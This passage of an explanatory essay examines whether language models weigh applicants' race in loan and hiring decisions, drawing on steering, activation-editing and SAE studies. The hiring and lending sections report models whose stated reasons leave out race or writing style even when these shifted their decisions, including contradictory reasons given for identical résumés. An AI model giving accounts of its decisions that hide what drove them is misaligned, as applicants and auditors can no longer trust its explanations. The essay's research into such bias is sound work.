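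The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. Its decisions differed within only 22 pairs of applications, with only the one with the White-associated name approved in 12 pairs and only the one with the Black-associated name approved in 10. If race made no systematic difference, a split at least this uneven would occur 83% of the time. The average margins also did not differ significantly at any credit score level.

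These numbers make a large gap very unlikely, but they don't rule out one of half a percentage point. The name changed the decision in 22 pairs, but in no consistent direction, as one would expect if the model reacted slightly to individual names and not to race.

### The difference inside the model

The researchers then compared the activations at the last token of each application, where the model gives its answer. At each layer, they subtracted the activation for the White-associated name from the activation for the Black-associated name and averaged the differences over all the pairs. The length of this average difference, *μ*, grew from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer, then fell to about 8 in the final one.

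Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that the model amplifies racial information and then suppresses it before answering. The length of the difference between the groups' activations is weak evidence for this on its own. The difference was about 1% of the size of the activations at both layer 24 and layer 46, so it grew between those layers mostly because the activations grew. It may likewise have shrunk at the end because the activations shrank. The cosine similarity of paired activations, which ignores their length, fell slightly in the last layer, whereas one would expect it to rise if that layer had removed the difference between the groups.

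There is better evidence that the activations encode something related to race. When the researchers paired names from the same racial group, the average difference was much shorter. So something systematic separates the two sets of names, but it could be a property that happens to correlate with race in these 30 names, such as how common they are.

### Reversing the decisions

To find out whether this difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann replaced the activation *h* at one layer with

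*h* + *d* × *α* × *μ*.

Here *d* is +1 to move the activation towards the Black-associated names and −1 to move it towards the White-associated ones, and *α* is the dose. A dose of 1 would add the average natural difference, *μ*, which is about 1% of the size of an activation. The researchers used doses from 5 to 40, and a dose of 40 adds a vector about 40% as large as the activation.

They tested 100 of the pairs. The model had approved 32 of the applications with White-associated names and 31 of those with Black-associated names.

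| Name on the application | Original decision | Steered towards | Decisions reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-associated | Approve | Black-associated names | Almost all, at dose 40 in layers 18 to 24 |
| Black-associated | Approve | White-associated names | Few |
| White-associated | Deny | Black-associated names | Few |
| Black-associated | Deny | White-associated names | Few |

The second row is a control for the first. The added vector has the same length in both, so if adding any vector of that length made the model deny loans, the approvals in the second row should have flipped too.

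Steering had little effect in the late layers, where the difference is longest. Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that the model has learned to ignore the information there, but it may have already settled on an answer by that point. To check whether the late difference was only noise, they took it from layer 46 and added it at layer 24. It reversed all 32 approvals at a dose of 10, which is lower than the dose layer 24's own difference needed.

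The doses in that comparison aren't directly comparable, because they multiply vectors of different lengths. If the difference at layer 46 were four times as long as the one at layer 24, a dose of 10 would move the activation as far as a dose of 40 did before. The result suggests that layer 24 is sensitive to the direction of the layer 46 difference, but not that this difference is a stronger signal.

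The placebo tests have a similar weakness. Steering with the difference between names from the same racial group reversed far fewer approvals, but this difference was much shorter, so the same dose changed the model's activations less. Scaling it to the length of the racial difference would make the comparison fairer.

The pattern also varied between models. Qwen2.5-14B treated the two groups equally in ordinary use as well, but steering mostly reversed its decisions on applications with Black-associated names. If the results for Gemma revealed a hidden prejudice against Black applicants, the same reasoning would suggest that Qwen has one against White applicants. Steering did not reliably reverse decisions in Llama-3.1-8B. At the layers where steering had an effect, the model gave A and B a combined probability of less than half, so it was no longer answering the question properly.

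### Whether Gemma weighed race

Tripathy and Buckmann call the racial information "decision-relevant" because adding more of it can change decisions, but they also conclude that Gemma did not use demographic information when it assessed the original applications. These claims are compatible, because information can play three roles in a decision. It is *encoded* if the activations carry it. It is *potentially decisive* if some change to it would alter the decision. It is *weighed* only if the model treats it as a consideration for or against the loan. The study provides good evidence that Gemma encoded something related to race and that this was potentially decisive, but no evidence that Gemma weighed it.

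A toy example shows how a factor could be potentially decisive without ever affecting a real application. Let *g* be 0 for a White-associated name and 1 for a Black-associated one, and suppose that for two otherwise identical applicants

margin = 0.4 − 0.1 × max(0, *g* − 10).

The model approves both applicants with a margin of 0.4, because the second term is zero until *g* passes 10. If researchers add 40 to the White applicant's *g*, her margin falls to −2.6 and the model refuses her. If they subtract 40 from the Black applicant's *g*, his margin stays at 0.4. Much like Gemma, this model treats the groups equally, reverses its decisions under large changes to *g*, and responds to changes in only one direction. Yet race does not affect its decision on any application it could actually receive.

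Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, built a small network with a similar property. It sorts inputs into classes A and B, and adding the average difference in activations between the classes changes its answer from B to A. In one of their two examples, the answer changes only because the addition switches on a unit that is inactive for every natural input. When they moved the altered activation back into the range of natural A activations, the answer no longer changed. The example used a dose of 1, so even a small dose can change the answer through a unit that natural inputs never activate.

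A defender of the hidden-bias reading might reply that race has a small influence at every dose, as in the formula margin = 0.4 − 0.02*g*. The natural difference would lower the margin by only 0.02, too little to change most decisions, while a dose of 40 would lower it by 0.8 and reverse the approval. But under this formula, steering Black applicants towards the White-associated names should raise their margins by the same amount and turn some refusals into approvals. Gemma produced few such reversals. That counts against the reply, though not decisively, because many of the refused applications may have been too weak for even a large dose to turn into approvals.

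The original 1,500 pairs are also, in effect, a test at dose 1, because changing the name shifts the activations by the natural difference. Approval rates stay almost the same, so race fails the weighing test's requirement that a factor affect decisions when the model runs normally. Its influence under steering is also lopsided, and the study doesn't report whether a better credit score protected an applicant from being refused.

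Credit scores, by contrast, affect Gemma's decisions without any steering. As scores rise above about 600, the model's margins and approval rates rise steadily. This meets the requirements of direction, strength and ordinary running. Researchers would still need to check whether other facts can outweigh or cancel the influence, but the evidence that Gemma weighs credit scores is already much better than the evidence that it weighs race.

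### When race does affect lending decisions

Race has also affected models' lending decisions in experiments that didn't use steering. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2025) gave commercial models real mortgage applications in which they stated the applicant's race and varied the credit score. On average, Black applicants needed scores about 52 points higher than otherwise identical White applicants to have the same chance of approval. With the researchers' main model, GPT-4 Turbo, the gap in approval rates was 8.5 percentage points for applicants with average scores and 13.3 points for those with low scores. The gap disappeared when the prompt told the model to "use no bias".

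This looks more like weighing, because race affected decisions at its ordinary values, and a better credit score could offset that effect or an instruction could cancel it. But these are only patterns in decisions, and the loan officer's tiredness could produce a similar pattern in her decisions.

A factor can also count against an applicant in one part of a model's answer and in their favour in another. Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, asked an open Mistral model about loan applicants who differed only in race. At low credit scores, the model proposed higher interest rates for Black men than for White men, but it was also more confident that the bank should lend to the Black men. A judgement that Black men are riskier borrowers would explain the higher rates but not the greater confidence. In several open models, adding a vector designed to counteract the influence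 of race reduced the racial gap by about a third on average, so the directions used to build these vectors probably carried part of that influence.

A model that ignores names may still respond to other signs of race. Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Reasons*, made 8,373 pairs from real mortgage applications by changing only the description of the neighbourhood. The description gave the percentage of residents from minority groups and the area's relative income, and the incomes in each pair were closely matched. Llama-3.1-8B, which had treated names equally in Tripathy and Buckmann's study, refused 54.7% of applicants from mostly Hispanic areas of New York and 34.0% of the same applicants when they appeared to live in mostly White areas. The prompts left out credit scores, which may have made the model rely more on the neighbourhood. Even so, Llama's equal treatment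 of names in one experiment does not show that it ignores race.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that neighbourhood could affect a model's stated reasons more than its decisions. Mistral-7B refused people from minority and White areas at nearly the same rates. But when it refused both versions of an application, it usually listed more reasons for the one from a minority area. In New York, it gave an average of 3.47 reasons for Hispanic areas and 2.56 for White areas. A factor can therefore influence the letter an applicant receives without changing whether she gets the loan.

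### A hiring study with hidden influence

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025), race and gender affected hiring decisions but were missing from the models' stated reasoning. The study tested several models, including Gemma-3-12B, on real résumés with different names and pronouns. Every prompt warned against bias. With simple prompts, racial gaps in the open models' interview rates were below 2 percentage points. Gaps reached 12 points when the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. In these cases, the models consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men.

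Gemma's result here runs in the opposite direction from what a general prejudice inferred from the mortgage steering results would predict. The results don't conflict, because the two tasks are different, but they show that a reversal under strong steering reveals little about ordinary behaviour on other tasks.

The researchers searched several models' stated reasoning for race and gender and found no mention of either. They looked most closely at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. In one case, its stated reason for accepting Tamika Williams was that her government experience was transferable. It rejected Todd Baker, who had the same résumé, and one stated reason was that his experience was mostly in government and the military.

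*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) found similar omissions in lending. The researchers had a language model suggest factors that might matter, then changed each factor in up to 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Gemma-3-12B approved applicants 3.3 percentage points more often when they wrote formally and 3.5 points more often when they seemed proficient in English, but seldom gave either as a reason. Conversely, Grok 4.1 Fast often described demographic details as irrelevant to a loan. So whether a model's stated reasoning mentions a factor is a poor guide to whether that factor affected the decision.

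Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the influence of race and gender. They found a direction for each by comparing average activations on a separate set of made-up scenarios. At every layer and token, they set the activation's value along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups' averages. If the averages were 3 and 1, every candidate would get 2. This reduced the gaps to under 1 point in most cases and under 2.5 in all. Editing along the same directions, which came partly from names, also reduced the gap when the only clue to race was a connection to a historically Black university.

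This is stronger evidence than the reversals in the mortgage study because the researchers removed a difference that was already present, instead of adding many times as much of it, and an influence on ordinary decisions shrank. But the edit had side effects. In the realistic setting, it raised Gemma-3-12B's overall acceptance rate from 53.5% to 67.0%. If one of two equal groups trails the other by 12 points, raising it to match increases the overall rate by only 6. Doing the same for gender would add at most another 6, so the edit must also have made the model more lenient. The side effects were smaller in Gemma-2 27B, whose acceptance rate and score on a general knowledge test both fell by less than half a point.

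Even here, the models may not have weighed race. The prompts said that race should not matter, and if the models were treating it as a consideration they could set aside, that instruction should have removed its influence. Race might instead have worked like the loan officer's tiredness, changing how the models assessed other facts. The two verdicts on the same government experience fit that explanation, but they would also fit a model that favoured a candidate for her race and then made up a different reason. Neither the interview rates nor the intervention shows which explanation is right.

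### Looking for a feature labelled "race"

If the bank searched its model for a "race" feature and found none, it would be a mistake to tell Ana that her race played no part. Tripathy and Buckmann applied SAEs with about 16,000 features to four layers of Gemma and looked for features whose activity differed between the two groups of names. The features that differed most had no recognisable connection to race, even though the groups' average activations clearly differed. The researchers suggest that the information may be spread across many features, or that the SAEs were too small to isolate it. An SAE's training penalty also tends to remove a difference of only 1% when it is spread over many directions.

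Race seems not to have affected decisions in that study, but it did in the models that Ahsan and Wallace (2025) examined in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* In each of two Gemma 2 models, they found a feature that was active on mentions of African-American identity in hospital notes. The features also responded to stigmatising subjects, such as cocaine in the smaller model. Amplifying the features made the models much more likely to predict that a patient would become belligerent, though the models' explanations never mentioned race.

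Removing such a feature also had a large effect on a simple task. When the smaller model wrote fictional cases of cocaine abuse, 88% of the patients were Black, and removing the feature reduced this to 46%. Ahsan and Wallace then tried more realistic tasks, such as judging from a patient's notes whether the patient was at risk of cocaine abuse. Changing only the patient's stated race shifted the models' answers slightly but consistently. Removing all the features with race-related labels, seven in one model and nine in the other, changed the balance between "yes" and "no" by less than 3%. It narrowed the racial gap slightly in two of the five tests and left it unchanged in the other three.

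Most of the influence of race on these answers must therefore have passed through activity that had no racial label. An auditor who looked only at the labelled features would have missed that influence, so the absence of a label does not show that a model ignored a factor. The labelled features were present and could change answers when amplified, but they contributed little to the realistic decisions, so finding a labelled feature does not show that the model weighed the factor either.

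The bank can give Ana a better answer by changing the clues to her race in her file, including her name and neighbourhood, and measuring how much the decision margin changes. If the margin doesn't change, she has some evidence that race did not affect her refusal, even if the model encodes race. If it does change, race made a difference, and she has good grounds to challenge the decision even if nobody can show that the model weighed race.
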